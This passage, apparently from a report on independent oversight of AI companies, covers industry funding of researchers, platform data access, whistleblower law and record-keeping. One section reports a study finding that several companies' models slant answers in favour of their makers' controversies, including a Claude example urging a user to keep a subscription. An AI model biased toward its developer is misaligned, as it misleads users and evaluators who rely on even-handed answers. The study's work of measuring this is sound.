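Many university researchers also take industry money, so they aren't necessarily more independent than other evaluators. The effect of such funding is easier to measure in medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies with company funding were 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies. Part of the difference may arise because companies fund the products most likely to work, but the review found that standard measures of study quality didn't explain it.

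No comparable estimate exists for AI. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't show that any of them changed a result. The funding is more likely to affect their choice of topic, since a professor who needs free computing power for next year's project may prefer to study how to make models more efficient rather than whether the models' developer misled the public.

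Researchers who take no money from a company can still depend on it for data, as happened in a social media study of the 2020 US election. Meta worked with outside academics who took no payment from it and had the final say over their papers' conclusions, but Meta's employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its news feed around the election, so the academics hadn't studied the usual feed.

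Companies can also withdraw data they used to share. X ended free access to its API in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and reporters used to see which posts were spreading. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives approved researchers a right to some data from the largest platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

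That right applies only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. A similar right would also be harder to design for chatbots. Anyone can read a public post on X, but a researcher who wants to know how ChatGPT responds to distressed teenagers needs their private conversations. OpenAI has a good reason not to share those, but withholding them also protects the company from scrutiny.

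### Employees who speak out

Employees can see inside a company without being invited, but the company can make it expensive for them to talk. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI released former employees from the clause and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, though a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

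In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety culture. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that AI companies weren't "being nearly careful enough". Because Robinson helped write the reports that outsiders rely on, his criticism carries more weight than most. But one departing employee sees only part of a company and may be angry with it, which is a reason to check his claims against records.

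California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report concerns. A developer can't punish them or use a contract to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports.

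The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who came across an alarming test result would have to rely on other laws. It covers reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to a newspaper. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer's concern that a chatbot was encouraging a few teenagers to harm themselves wouldn't meet that standard.

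Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, federal law also protects its employees if they report that the company has misled investors. But many of the worst risks from AI may involve no broken law, and employees would find those hardest to report safely.

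### Asking the company's own model

A person who hears about a scandal at an AI company may ask a chatbot what to think of it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models play down their makers' controversies. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. Some prompts asked for a single clear recommendation, such as whether the user should change how they dealt with the company. The researchers scored how favourable each answer was.

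A simple comparison could mislead, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are more favourable about every company. Finke and Casper therefore tested whether a company's models were unusually favourable about that company, compared with how models treated the others. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI all favoured their own makers (p < 0.00001). There was no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. xAI scored 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a company's models are completely favourable about it and completely unfavourable about everyone else. No usable model would come close to 1, so 0.15 is larger than it sounds. In one case, after reading about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, Claude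 Opus 4.7 advised the user to keep their subscription.

That advice could be sensible, so a single conversation can't reveal the bias. The results for companies that seemed neutral are also less certain than they look. The automatic search found only two suitable stories about Alibaba, and the researchers added ten by hand. They also used a Google model to help choose the stories, and this could have affected which Google controversies were included.

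Finke and Casper don't know why the bias exists, though users get the same slanted answer whatever the cause. A company may have trained it in deliberately, or it may be a side effect of other training choices or a form of misalignment that nobody chose. A deliberate bias would contradict the standards that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published, which favour even-handed answers.

This could matter to professional evaluators too. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. Calculating a growth rate is very different from commenting on a scandal, and there is no evidence that Claude distorted METR's results. But an evaluator who asks a model to summarise hundreds of its developer's internal documents would be wise to repeat the task with another company's model.

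### When record-keeping changes the record

Auditors, regulators and courts depend on records, so laws often require companies to keep more of them. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that these requirements can change the work the records are supposed to document. In the title, "capture" refers to reorganising work so that a system can record it, and to the effects that follow, rather than to corporate capture.

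Suppose a regulator requires a form for every safety decision, with boxes for the risk, the test and the result. Staff will tend to describe their decisions in ways that fit the boxes, and a manager may start to prefer risks that come with a test. The form has no box for an engineer's vague feeling that a model is behaving oddly. The regulator receives thousands of complete forms and sees an orderly process, though some of that order comes from the form itself.

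The paper supports its argument with a survey of 100 practitioners, who described tension between the records their organisations wanted for themselves and those outsiders required. Some also reported that employees resisted the new practices. Employees have some reason to resist, because a log that helps an investigator trace a bad decision also lets a manager watch the person who made it. Such a survey can show that these problems occur, but not how often they have misled a regulator.

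Keeping fewer records wouldn't solve the problem, because Dana would have nothing to consult if her AI assistant's provider had kept none. But overseers should expect people to write differently once they know who will read their words. METR's November assessment drew partly on informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much more productive AI made them. If regulators began to demand every such poll, the company's lawyers might advise staff to stop running them. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with employees, who could then share some of what they no longer put in writing.
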